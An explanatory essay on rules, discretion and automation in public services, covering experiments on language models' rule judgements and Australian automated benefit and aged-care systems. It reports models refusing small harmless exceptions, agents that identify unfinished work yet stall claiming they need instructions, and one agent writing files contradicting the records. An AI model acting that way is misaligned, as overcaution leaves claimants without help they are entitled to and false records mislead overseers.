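In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) ran five experiments on 13 models to test whether a rule's purpose, as well as its text, affects judgments about who has broken it. In one example, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy animals from disturbing customers. A customer with a quiet guide dog violates the rule's text but not its purpose, and one with a squawking parrot does the reverse. The other rules concerned vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting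 wild animals. After each case, people and models rated how far they agreed that the person had broken the rule.

In the first experiment, with 115 people and four models, a rule's text and its purpose both affected the judgements of people and models. On cases already published online, violating the text shifted people's ratings by 3.08 points on a seven-point scale and the models' by 3.08 to 4.2 points. The text therefore affected the models' ratings at least as much as people's, but the purpose also had a strong effect on the models. The pattern held for new cases that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended, so it was not just due to memory of published examples.

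The second experiment found the same sensitivity in four newer and smaller models, under different instructions and with the rating scale reversed. In two other experiments, the researchers told models either that they had four seconds to answer or that they had to reflect for fifteen seconds. People give more weight to a rule's purpose when they are in a hurry. Some models shifted the same way, while others shifted differently or not at all.

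The last experiment used models released by early July 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and varied how much they reasoned before answering. Both a rule's text and its purpose affected every model's answers. More reasoning made no detectable difference for most models, but Claude Sonnet 5 relied somewhat less on the text when it reasoned more.

### Why the results differ

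Both this research and the exceptions experiment tested GPT-4o. The model took account of a rule's purpose when judging whether somebody had broken the rule, but it refused almost every exception when asked to act on a policy. An inability to understand what rules are for therefore can't explain its refusals, which probably resulted from how the tasks differed.

The most obvious difference is in what the models were asked. Nunes and colleagues stated the purpose of each rule and asked whether someone had broken it, so a model could take the purpose into account when interpreting the rule. The food-stamp policy can't be interpreted this way, because an income of $151 is above $150 on any reading and the scenario does not explain why the limit exists. To approve the family, the model has to set aside a policy that clearly excludes them. The funeral case is similar, since a model might correctly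 identify the purpose of the savings limit, which is to measure need, and still refuse the woman because she is over it.

The role assigned to the model may also matter. The exceptions scenarios usually cast the model as someone working under a policy, such as a loan officer, and never mentioned any power to waive it. A real employee without that power might be right to refuse an exception. But changing the role does not reliably change the answer. GPT-4o became sensitive to sympathy when Posner and Saran cast it as a scholar, but not when they asked it to imagine being a subject in a social science experiment.

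A third possible explanation is the stakes. The models were most flexible in two cases where strictness would hurt someone who was not at fault: the damaged shirt, and running a red light to help someone who might have collapsed. They were no less strict about a cent's worth of flour, where an exception could hardly have done any harm.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. In a better test, models and current benefits officials would get the same file and be told the purpose of the limit and who may waive it. They could then approve, refuse or refer the case.

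None of the experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, and the results for older models show no simple trend. The newer Gemini model followed the law more closely than its predecessor on choice of law, and GPT-5 followed it more closely than GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 5's results suggest that extra reasoning can make a model slightly less literal. Rule-based systems are as rigid as predicted unless their designers provide for exceptions. The evidence on language models supports the narrower claim that many models from 2024 and 2025 refused small, harmless exceptions that most laypeople would have granted.

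### Is strictness fairer?

Merton himself recognised the value of impersonal treatment. He observed that when officials give somebody personal treatment, their colleagues resent it as favouritism or nepotism, and that this resentment helps to protect the office. Lawyers make a similar argument about courts. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), a study of the German Federal Constitutional Court, reports the common view that judges secure equal treatment partly by consistently using a recognised set of arguments.

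The exceptions experiment partly supports this argument. If 79.1% of people would approve the family with $151 and 20.9% would refuse it, two people picked at random would disagree about the same family 33% of the time (2 × 0.791 × 0.209). For the pizza customer at 10.01 miles, they would disagree 48% of the time. A family's outcome would depend on who handled its case, whereas a model that always refuses treats all such families alike. In the war-crimes appeal, the judges' flexibility helped the defendant they found sympathetic, and impersonal rules are meant to prevent that kind of favouritism.

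But equal treatment requires consistency, and a model that always approved the family with $151 would be as consistent as one that always refused it. An office could write the exception down, either by ignoring the first $5 over the limit or by reducing the benefit gradually as income rises. Both rules would treat everyone alike. The $5 allowance would only move the cut-off to $155, so a family with $156 would still lose out over one dollar, while a gradual reduction would avoid this.

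Applying a rule strictly can also treat people unequally. A shop that refuses to take back a shirt torn in the post treats that customer like one who tore it at home, although the rule exists to distinguish between them. Consistency also doesn't help when a rule is harsh on everyone it applies to, as the Dutch all-or-nothing repayment rule for childcare benefits was.

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness may be preferable where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. Both conditions often hold in public administration, where an exception for one claimant can give the next one grounds to complain. A strict model is therefore easiest to justify when the rule is clear and claimants can quickly reach someone who can waive it. Where the rules leave the choice open, a model may not even be consistent.

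## What do language models do when the rules leave the choice open?

Many rules specify what an official should consider but leave the decision to the official. Suppose the unemployment office could pay a claimant with savings above the limit in cases of "exceptional hardship". Whoever handled the claim of the woman with the funeral bill would then have to judge whether the bill counted as exceptional hardship.

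Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019), in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, use the term "artificial discretion" for AI that supports or automates choices the rules leave open. They expected it to reduce faults of human discretion such as prejudice, corruption, and judgement that varies between officials or as one official gets tired. They recommended automation for tasks with little discretion, such as issuing parking tickets, and a supporting role for AI where data are scarce or success is hard to define. But they did not know how much discretion a task could involve before officials would do it better. Researchers have since tested whether general-purpose language models, which offices could not yet buy when the paper was written, are as consistent as Young and colleagues hoped.

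### Working out the rule while deciding

Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, argue that algorithms fail in unanticipated cases. An official works out what the policy means for such a case before deciding it, while an algorithm applies a boundary already fixed by its training. The algorithm's developers can move the boundary only afterwards, if they learn of the mistake.

In 2008, mothers protested when Facebook removed photographs of them breastfeeding, and the company changed its ban on nudity to allow such pictures. Its moderators then had to decide whether a picture still qualified if the baby wasn't feeding, or if an older child or an adult was at the breast. They debated each new kind of case and its implications before deciding what to allow. The software that Facebook later used to detect nudity removed pictures according to patterns in its training data, without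 moderators first debating new kinds of cases.

Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that more data would not solve the problem, because society keeps changing and some combinations of circumstances are extremely rare. Even ten times as much data might add only one more example of a rare combination. They support the argument with case studies and do not measure how well officials handle new situations.

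The argument applies less well to language models than to the classifiers of 2019. A language model can discuss an unfamiliar case before answering, and in the guide-dog experiments models took account of a rule's purpose even in newly written cases. But a model does not normally learn from its own decisions. A clerk who accepted a funeral bill as hardship last week will probably remember it this week, while a model's earlier decision has no effect on its next one unless the office stores it and shows it to the model.

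### Ranking homeless households in St. Louis

US homelessness services don't have enough housing for everyone, and federal policy requires them to consider vulnerability when they choose who gets it. St. Louis has used two scoring systems for this. One is the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that scores people on matters such as housing history and health. Caseworkers use the scores but don't have to follow them.

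*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this ranking. The researchers used questionnaires that 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people answered between 2021 and 2024. Models are unreliable at ordering long lists, so the researchers showed them two households at a time and asked which needed more intensive help. The single adults alone form 52,650 pairs, and each run used a random 40% of the pairs.

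A method called rank centrality turned these choices into a ranking. It is based on a random walk between households, where each step leads to a household that the language model judged more vulnerable than the current one, picked at random if there are several. A household's score is the share of time a long walk spends there. The score is highest for households that were judged more vulnerable in many comparisons, especially against others that were often judged more vulnerable themselves.

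The answers were confidential, so the researchers used two models that could run on their own computers, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. Both are small and now old. Each model ranked every group twice. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Group | Llama's two runs | DeepSeek's two runs | Llama and VI-SPDAT (each run) | DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT (each run) |
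|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

With correlations this low, a household near the top of one list could be far down the next, even though its file had not changed. Llama's rankings had a slight negative correlation with the official score, while DeepSeek's had a slight positive one. Pokharel and colleagues then looked for the answers that best predicted a household's place. Living in a car predicted a higher place for single adults in one of Llama's first two rankings and a lower place in the other.

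Some of the disagreement between runs must come from comparing a different random set of pairs each time. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because each single adult was in about 130 comparisons per run.

Researchers have criticised the VI-SPDAT questionnaire for racial bias and for oversimplifying people's needs, so a model that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also checked which rankings best predicted who received intensive housing help. They measured the chance that a household that received this help ranked above one that did not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored 0.69, Llama about 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52. For families and young people, every ranking, including the official ones, scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Caseworkers' decisions also depended on what housing was available at the time,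 which no ranking could predict.

The study has no human baseline for consistency, because nobody asked caseworkers to rank the same households twice. There is some evidence that St. Louis caseworkers departed from rules systematically. *Beyond Automation* (Pokharel, 2025) summarises an earlier analysis that fitted short decision rules to the caseworkers' choices and then examined the choices they mispredicted. The caseworkers departed from the rules for households they considered less vulnerable, and these households benefited more than they would have from random departures.

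### Preferences that go round in circles

A model can also contradict itself within a single run. It might put household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, so that no ranking fits all three choices. In a follow-up, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured this with a coefficient from 1940:

ζ = 1 − *T* / *T*max

Here *T* is the number of such circles among all sets of three households, and *T*max is the largest number possible. A judge whose choices form no circles scores 1. For a large group, ζ is close to 1 − 4*r*, where *r* is the share of sets of three that form a circle. A judge who tossed a coin for every pair would produce circles in about a quarter of the sets and score about 0.

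The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the St. Louis records and on emergency-department records from a hospital. Llama-3-8B had the highest ζ on all four datasets, but Qwen2.5-7B produced the most similar rankings from one run to the next, despite having the lowest ζ on three of them. A model can repeat the same contradictions in every run, so an office that checked only whether two runs agreed would miss them. Neither measure would reveal a consistently biased model.

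*Can LLMs Rank?* suggests that an office first compare every pair in a small sample, such as 30 households, which takes 435 comparisons. If ζ is low, the model's judgements conflict with one another and more comparisons will not help. If ζ is high but the rankings still change between runs, the office needs more comparisons.

### A closer match with lay people

Models came closer to human judgement in the other half of *Street-Level AI*. Kube and colleagues had earlier shown 458 people online ten pairs of households and asked which household in each pair should get transitional housing, which is longer and more intensive, and which should get an emergency shelter. Some favoured households at higher risk of becoming homeless again, and others favoured those at lower risk.

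Pokharel and colleagues gave the same ten pairs to eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, and repeated each question ten times. Most of the models were larger than the two used for ranking. Given only the households' details, the models, like lay people, favoured the higher-risk household in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others. They mostly gave the same answer when a pair was repeated. Given only the predicted risks, each model consistently favoured one kind of household, as people did.

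These models may have been steadier because they were larger, or because a short table is easier to judge than a questionnaire with dozens of answers. Both changed at once, so the study cannot show which explanation is right. Resembling lay people is also a low standard for a system that might replace trained caseworkers. GPT-4 at first declined to choose, saying it was unqualified, and the researchers repeated the request until it answered. In a real office, it might have been better to pass the case to a caseworker.

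### Are other models more consistent?

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations questions about healthcare decisions, ten times each, with answers on a five- or seven-point scale. The median share of runs in which a model gave its most common answer was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. That is far above chance, but roughly one run in six to one in three still produced a different answer. Many of those differences may be a single point on the scale, which would matter only if an office had set a cut-off between the two answers.

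*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people and models on 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard that law often leaves open. The models' answers generally fell within the range of people's but were much more tightly clustered. On a question about immigrant detention, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of comparisons. Replacing many officials with one model might therefore make decisions more uniform and shift them all in the same direction.

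The evidence on legal disputes is mixed. Posner and Saran cite a test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 decided invented cases. Some models gave inconsistent answers to the same question in up to half of the cases, even with the randomness setting at zero. GPT-5 had a perfect record in Posner and Saran's own car-crash experiment at a default setting that allows random variation, so a newer model can apply even a loose standard reliably. But the facts in that experiment pointed to one correct answer, so it does not show what GPT-5 would do if the law left the choice open.

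### Agents that read the file and stop

An agent has to decide what to do as well as what to conclude. Kozachek and Srivastava's public-service experiment, which found large differences between models under vague instructions, also recorded what the agents did with the files. The researchers had placed unresolved issues in the records, such as reviews awaiting a decision, gaps in the data, and groups receiving less than their share. An agent could find and resolve all of them within the authority of the team it worked for.

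Agents given open-ended prompts read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When explicitly told to write a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%. Across the whole experiment, rereading files accounted for 27.3% of the agents' steps.

Doing nothing is defensible when a prompt assigns no task, but less so when someone asks the agent to look at the files and see what needs doing. Nine of the ten models in the main experiment also received that instruction. They identified at least one piece of unfinished business in 59% of runs but worked on any in only 3.1%. In about a third of runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction, but the researchers had given it no way to ask anyone. In a real office, some of these agents might have asked a useful question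 instead of doing nothing.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Claude Sonnet 4 for this instruction, was far more active. It worked on unfinished business in 87% of runs, but in 35% it wrote at least one file that contradicted the records, for example by giving a wrong budget figure. No other model contradicted the records under this instruction. A model that writes more has more chances to make a mistake, though Qwen2.5-7B worked on unfinished business in 20% of its runs without doing so.

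Small changes in wording also affected the responses. In the education scenario, when told "Do what you want," Qwen2.5-7B wrote in 60% of runs that it needed an instruction. Two paraphrases of that prompt changed the rate to 0% and 100%, with ten runs for each.

Stronger agents might leave less work undone than those in the main experiment. Four of the ten models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and most of the rest were cheaper or older commercial models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In a repeat of one scenario, however, the newer Claude model contradicted the records in 40% of runs, compared with 13% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, though each figure comes from only 15 runs.

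### Language models in public offices

Public bodies already use language models, but using one to draft a letter is very different from letting an agent handle a case. Kozachek and Srivastava cite a survey, published in 2025, in which 45% of UK public-service professionals said that generative AI was in use in their area of work, but only 32% reported clear guidance on using it. Staff may turn to these tools before their employer has decided how to control them. Pokharel and colleagues cite a 2024 *Guardian* report of an AI ban in the Australian state of Victoria after a child protection worker used ChatGPT in a court case.

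Governments are encouraging wider use of language models. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) report in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* that the US Department of Homeland Security has published a guide to generative AI for officials, and that Canada has partnered with a language-model company to look for uses in public services. The researchers also worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. They tested whether Llama 3.1 could tell from caseworkers' notes if a family was meeting its agreed goals. The model could help to flag progress, but it missed developments that took social-work training to recognise, which is where the workers most wanted help.

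Kozachek and Srivastava describe one system in use. Their university chose Mistral-Small-2603 as an admissions advice assistant after running their test. The model wrote few files, but none contradicted the records or consisted of generic filler. The university preferred an assistant that did too little to one that gave applicants wrong information. None of these examples is an agent that decides claims by itself, and they do not show how many offices use such an agent.

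### What an unpredictable agent means for a claimant

Merton's rigid official would refuse the woman with the funeral bill every time, whereas an AI agent with discretion over hardship might approve her request one day and refuse it the next. This variation fits neither side of Weber's contrast between bureaucracy and rule by personal favour, because neither a rule nor anyone's preference explains the result.

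When an agent's decisions vary from run to run, people who reapply have an advantage. Suppose an agent would approve a claimant's application in 70% of runs. If she applied twice and the runs were independent, she would have a 91% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.3²). Claimants who knew to reapply would do better than equally needy ones who accepted the first refusal. The office could remove this advantage by reusing its first answer, but that answer would still depend on chance.

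Unfinished work can be harder to detect than a wrong decision. A refusal gives the woman a letter she can challenge, but if an agent reads her file, notes that it needs a decision and stops, she may have nothing to appeal. Checking the agent's decisions for errors would not reveal the problem, so the office would also have to count the cases the agent left undecided.

Human offices have backlogs too, and officials differ in their decisions, as the record of asylum judges shows. The experiments show that these faults need a different remedy than rigidity does. Giving a strict model more discretion may help it make justified exceptions, but it also leaves more room for chance. If the office instead wrote into its guidance that funeral costs count as exceptional hardship, the woman's result would be easier to predict, but the result for a claimant with a different unexpected bill would still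 depend on how the agent read "exceptional".

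## Where does an official's discretion go when a decision is automated?

When an office writes into its guidance that funeral costs count as exceptional hardship, whoever writes the guidance makes a choice that the official handling the claim used to make. Software can move choices in the same way, often without anyone announcing it. Displaced discretion is the prediction that such choices pass from frontline officials to the people behind the software. It can be tested on two Australian systems, one for jobseekers and one for older people who need care at home.

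### Policy made at the counter

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that frontline officials such as teachers, police officers, social workers and benefits staff make policy themselves, although they are supposed to carry out policies made by others. Their daily decisions and routines add up to what the public receives. For example, a legislature may promise help in cases of exceptional hardship, but if counter staff only accept hardship claims that come with a receipt, they have in effect changed the policy to exclude claimants without one.

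Lipsky thought discretion was unavoidable, partly because no set of rules covers every situation and the goals behind the rules often conflict. A benefits office has to help people in need and turn away people who are not entitled, and the rules seldom settle how much of one goal to give up for the other. Officials are also short of time. A clerk who sees 30 claimants in a day has about 15 minutes for each. Lipsky thought hiring more clerks might not help for long, because a better service attracts more demand.

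Workers develop habits to cope. They ration their help by making people queue, come back or fill in another form. They volunteer less information, pick the clients most likely to succeed, and sort people roughly into deserving and undeserving. These habits make the job bearable, but they can harm clients, and no legislator voted for them. The rules allow a clerk to ask the woman with the funeral bill about the extra €300 or to write down €6,300 and call the next number, and the choice may depend on how busy the clerk is.

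The political theorist Bernardo Zacka studied the moral side of the job in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017). He worked as a receptionist at an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States, where staff owed each client speed, fairness, care and respect but could rarely provide them all. Zacka observed that this strain pushes workers towards a narrower idea of their role. Some become indifferent and only process people, some become caregivers who devote their time to a few clients, and some become enforcers who look for cheats. Arguing with colleagues about hard cases helps keep them from going too far in one direction. If Zacka is right, automating a decision may also put an end to those arguments, since staff have less reason to discuss cases.

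### From the counter to the system

The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) that computers were changing who exercised discretion. They described three successive kinds of office. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the claimant, reads the papers and decides. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official types the facts into set fields and the program largely determines the answer. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles the case from start to finish, and the remaining staff build the system, manage it or answer the public's questions about it.

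Bovens and Zouridis's main examples were Dutch student grants and traffic fines. A roadside camera photographs a speeding car, a computer matches the number plate to an owner, and a fine arrives in the post without any official having considered the driver's case. They were writing about agencies that process large numbers of standard cases, and did not expect teaching or police patrols to be automated in this way.

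In a system-level office, someone still has to make choices, but they make them before any claimant applies. A designer turning the savings limit into code must decide whether "savings" includes money the claimant already owes, which day's balance counts and whether the form has a field for debts. The statute may not address any of these points, and the designer's reading then applies to every claimant in the country.

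Bovens and Zouridis thought automation improved equality before the law, because an individual official's whims no longer affected decisions. They also saw a constitutional problem, since courts, parliaments and appeal bodies had ways of controlling officials who decide cases but little experience of controlling the people who translate a law into software.

### A discretion that nobody coded

Australia requires many people on unemployment payments to attend appointments and look for work, duties known as mutual obligations. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, can suspend, reduce or cancel the payments of those who persistently fail to do so without a reasonable excuse. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations runs it with Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits.

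A 2022 law gave officials more discretion over cancelling payments. An official who decided that someone had no reasonable excuse now had to decide separately whether to cancel. Nobody changed the software to allow for this second decision, so it went on cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about federal agencies, investigated and published *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't". Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025) reports 964 unlawful cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024.

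iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* gives two reasons for the error. The change in the law was not meant to create extra work on systems and processes, and people wrongly assumed that the part of the department that drafted the law knew how the automated system worked. The error went unnoticed for 17 months, until outside lawyers spotted it in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department then took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations.

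This case fits only half of the prediction. Frontline officials lost a choice that Parliament had just given them, but it is hard to say that the designers gained it. No designer considered 964 people and concluded that they should all lose their income. The drafters thought officials would decide, but the Ombudsman found that the officials "did not embark upon that discretionary consideration". The discretion disappeared, which counts against displaced discretion as Bovens and Zouridis described it.

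The people upstream did not clearly know what their system was doing. The Ombudsman noted that the department's legal review would have to establish what automation was taking place. Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* describes a separate assurance review, which checked whether anyone could trace the coded rules back to the law. Deloitte, a consultancy, found the computer system increasingly unstable.

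A paper office with an outdated manual could have made the same mistake, but a clerk there who heard about the new law from a colleague could have started applying it immediately. In the Ombudsman's view, the automated system "constrained decision-makers from exercising their discretion", so officials who knew the law might still have been unable to apply it.

The human part of the framework did badly too. Private employment service providers recommend which jobseekers should face penalties, and the Ombudsman examined their work in a second report in December 2025. According to *Employment services are failing and need radical overhaul* (2025), a statement by ACOSS, Australia's main welfare advocacy body, more than half of those recommendations were later overturned as wrong. Providers had also failed to record people's full circumstances, much as Lipsky would expect of workers with too many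 clients. But someone did check the providers' recommendations, whereas the software left out the check that the 2022 law required.

### How the aged care override went

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool came about more deliberately. Older people who want public funding for help at home, such as nursing or cleaning, first see a trained assessor. The Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, has eight ongoing funding levels. At launch, they ranged from about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year.

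The assessor enters the person's answers and test results into the tool, which includes 11 clinically validated instruments for use as needed. Those in its 2023 trial included scales for incontinence, depression, memory and mobility. One algorithm then uses the record to set a funding level, and another sets the person's priority. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so it belongs with rule-based systems rather than risk scores, although the department drew on trial data to develop the rules.

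An official, called an "assessment delegate", still formally sets the funding level, according to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. But the delegate has to follow methods laid down in the rules, and for home support those methods use the algorithm.

Assessors had expected to make the final decision. HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, reports that officials had told them they could apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results. A message in the released papers, prepared for 31 October 2025, announced a new edition of the assessment manual and told assessors not to use the override to move a person from, say, level 3 to level 4. They could still use it to recommend certain short-term care or a place in a residential home. The department called this a clarification and said it would make outcomes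 "consistent and equitable".

The choice therefore moved upstream, as predicted, but to departmental policy staff and their minister rather than to programmers. They could remove an override nationwide by revising a manual. Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant in the working group that helped to design the tool, has called the result a fundamental betrayal of what the group intended. Bovens and Zouridis's word "designers" fits this case only if it includes policy staff and ministers.

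The evidence behind the tool did not support removing the override. The consultancy Taylor Fry had reviewed the data from the 2023 trial, which covered 22,002 assessments. Its reviewers assumed that a person might still make the final funding decision, and called this assumption an important limitation of their opinion. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a while without letting it determine anyone's funding. Their brief did not include judging whether the system was good enough to replace the human decision-maker.

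Assessors still have some discretion in the home visit, where they choose which instruments to use and how to score an answer such as "I manage the stairs on good days". The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* criticises the department for attributing wrong results to these assessors while forbidding them to correct the results. Lipsky's work suggests that some assessors will respond by adjusting the answers they record until the algorithm produces the level they think is right. Frontline discretion would then survive, but it would be much harder to inspect than an override with written reasons.

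### What the Ombudsman could and could not establish

*Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by the opposition politician David Batt, cites officials' evidence to the Senate that people made 989 requests for review in the first five months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, or about 14 times as many a month. However, the programme changed at the same time, and publicity may have encouraged people to complain. If assessments ran at the half a million a year that the minister expects, there would be about one request for every 200 assessments.

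Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while people withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59% of the decisions they ruled on. This shows that many of the tool's results were wrong by the system's own standards, but it is not the tool's overall error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to persist.

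The Ombudsman released a report on the tool on 26 October 2026 and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's entries produce a result, and without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The department had also not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier automated debt scheme. One was for plain-language explanations, a route to review and public access to the rules and algorithms, and the other was for a body to audit automated decisions.

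The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. The department pointed to its trial and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This difference also helps explain why critics say there was no trial, while the department cites 22,000 trials. The trial collected data for a classification system and did not test the final system deciding people's funding with no override.

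The investigation did not examine the accuracy of the algorithm's clinical results, and the published criticisms do not establish it. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, an industry body, has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, but examples gathered from complaints cannot give an error rate. Another article in Aged Care Insite argues that each of the 11 instruments has an error rate and that the errors compound. If every instrument were right 95% of the time and erred independently, all 11 would be right in 57% of assessments (0.95¹¹). But assessors do not use every instrument each time, and one wrong score may not change the funding level, so the true effect could be much smaller.

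The government accepted six of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations, according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026). It did not adopt the most important one, a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests.

A Senate committee agreed with the Ombudsman a month later. According to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026), its interim report recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and that the government review what older people pay towards their care. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. The algorithm is probably only one cause. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission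 to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits, higher prices and the structure of co-payments among the things that hasten older people's decline.

### Shorter waits and more uniform results

Sam Rae, the aged care minister, accepts that the system "is not always getting it right" but says it is fairer, faster and more accurate than the one it replaced. He told the ABC, the public broadcaster, that the median wait for an assessment was under a month, down from as long as ten months.

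The ten-month wait seems to have been worse than typical. The audit office reported that the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days in October 2025, just before Support at Home began. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, but these figures suggest that waits did get shorter, though by much less than tenfold. An assessor would spend time on an override only when they disagreed with the result, so the government could probably have kept the override and most of the gain in speed.

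Uniformity is a better argument for the government's position. Funding is limited, and the department says a standard method distributes it consistently and equitably. If some assessors routinely moved their clients up a level, people with stricter assessors would get less for the same needs. The workers Lipsky described rationed services through queues and forms without admitting it, whereas a published formula would at least let people argue about the rationing. The government weakened this argument by waiting almost a year after the launch to publish information about the formula.

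Rae has offered an escalation route instead of an override, due to start on 11 January 2027. An assessor will be able to advise that the tool is unsuitable for someone with complex conditions, and if a departmental delegate agrees, the person will get an alternative assessment that draws on clinical advice. Rae calls escalation and override "importantly different". An override lets an official replace a result they think is wrong, whereas escalation requires the department to agree first that the tool cannot properly assess the person. Someone with ordinary conditions and a wrong result may therefore get no help from escalation. The new discretion sits with the department rather than with the assessor who visits the older person at home. An independent review of the algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

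### Prejudice at the counter

The best reason to take choices away from frontline officials is that some of them choose unfairly. In *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2019), Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos emailed simple requests for information to thousands of American public offices, such as libraries and sheriffs' offices. Offices answered about 72% of the emails signed with a distinctively white name and 68% of those signed with a distinctively black one. No rule required officials to ignore the remaining emails. This is an example of Lipsky's rationing, and the people it harmed would seldom have known about it.

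Discretion over penalties raises the same concern. For *Deciding to Discipline* (2009), Schram, Soss and colleagues gave welfare case managers in Florida invented cases and examined real penalty records. A previous penalty on the file raised the chance of another more for black clients than for white clients. The Australian law of 2022 gave officials a similar choice. If officials had exercised it, some of the 964 people who lost payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework would probably have kept them, but officials might have been more lenient with some people than with others.

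Australian evidence on this point is more limited. Brownlee (2026), in *Tax Ombudsman releases review on ATO bias risk*, reports that the Tax Ombudsman found the tax office must do more to guard against bias in its decisions. This finding concerns safeguards and does not show how often tax officials treat people unfairly.

Removing the override leaves this risk in aged care assessments, because a person still records the answers. An assessor who takes one woman's pain more seriously than another's will score them differently, and the algorithm will then give them different amounts of funding.

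Members of the Senate have voted for a bill that would let assessors overturn a result only when the tool has understated someone's needs or priority. Assessors could not use this power to cut a client's care, but they could still favour clients who are likeable or have persistent families. With a fixed budget, other people would then wait longer or get less. The department could limit the problem by requiring written reasons and publishing how often assessors override the tool for different groups of clients. The tool's designers could use the same records to find where the formula goes wrong, provided that assessors use the power.

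## Does a human decision-maker correct the machine?

An override helps claimants only if officials use it on the right cases, and many offices make using it slow and risky. Suppose a program refuses the woman with the funeral bill and a clerk has to confirm the result. Accepting the refusal takes one click, but overriding it takes a written reason and a supervisor's signature, say 20 minutes' work for a clerk who has 15 minutes per claimant. If the clerk overrides the refusal and she turns out to have been hiding money, the clerk is answerable for the mistake, whereas a clerk who confirms a wrong refusal has only followed the system. The prediction that oversight will be hollow rests largely on the idea that staff who have to justify overriding the program, but not agreeing with it, will agree even when they suspect a mistake.

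Frequent overriding can also be poor oversight. Suppose a system gets five of 100 cases wrong. An official who fixes four of those but replaces ten correct results with wrong ones increases the number of wrong decisions from five to 11. Good oversight depends on the official's ability to tell wrong results from right ones, which a count of overrides does not measure.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

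Automation bias also leads officials to follow the machine, because they trust it more than the other evidence in the file rather than because they want to avoid paperwork. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) contrasts this bias with algorithm aversion, in which people follow a machine's advice too little. Researchers have observed both, so officials will not necessarily favour the machine.

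Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it does not. The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the experiment gave no evidence of automation bias. A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

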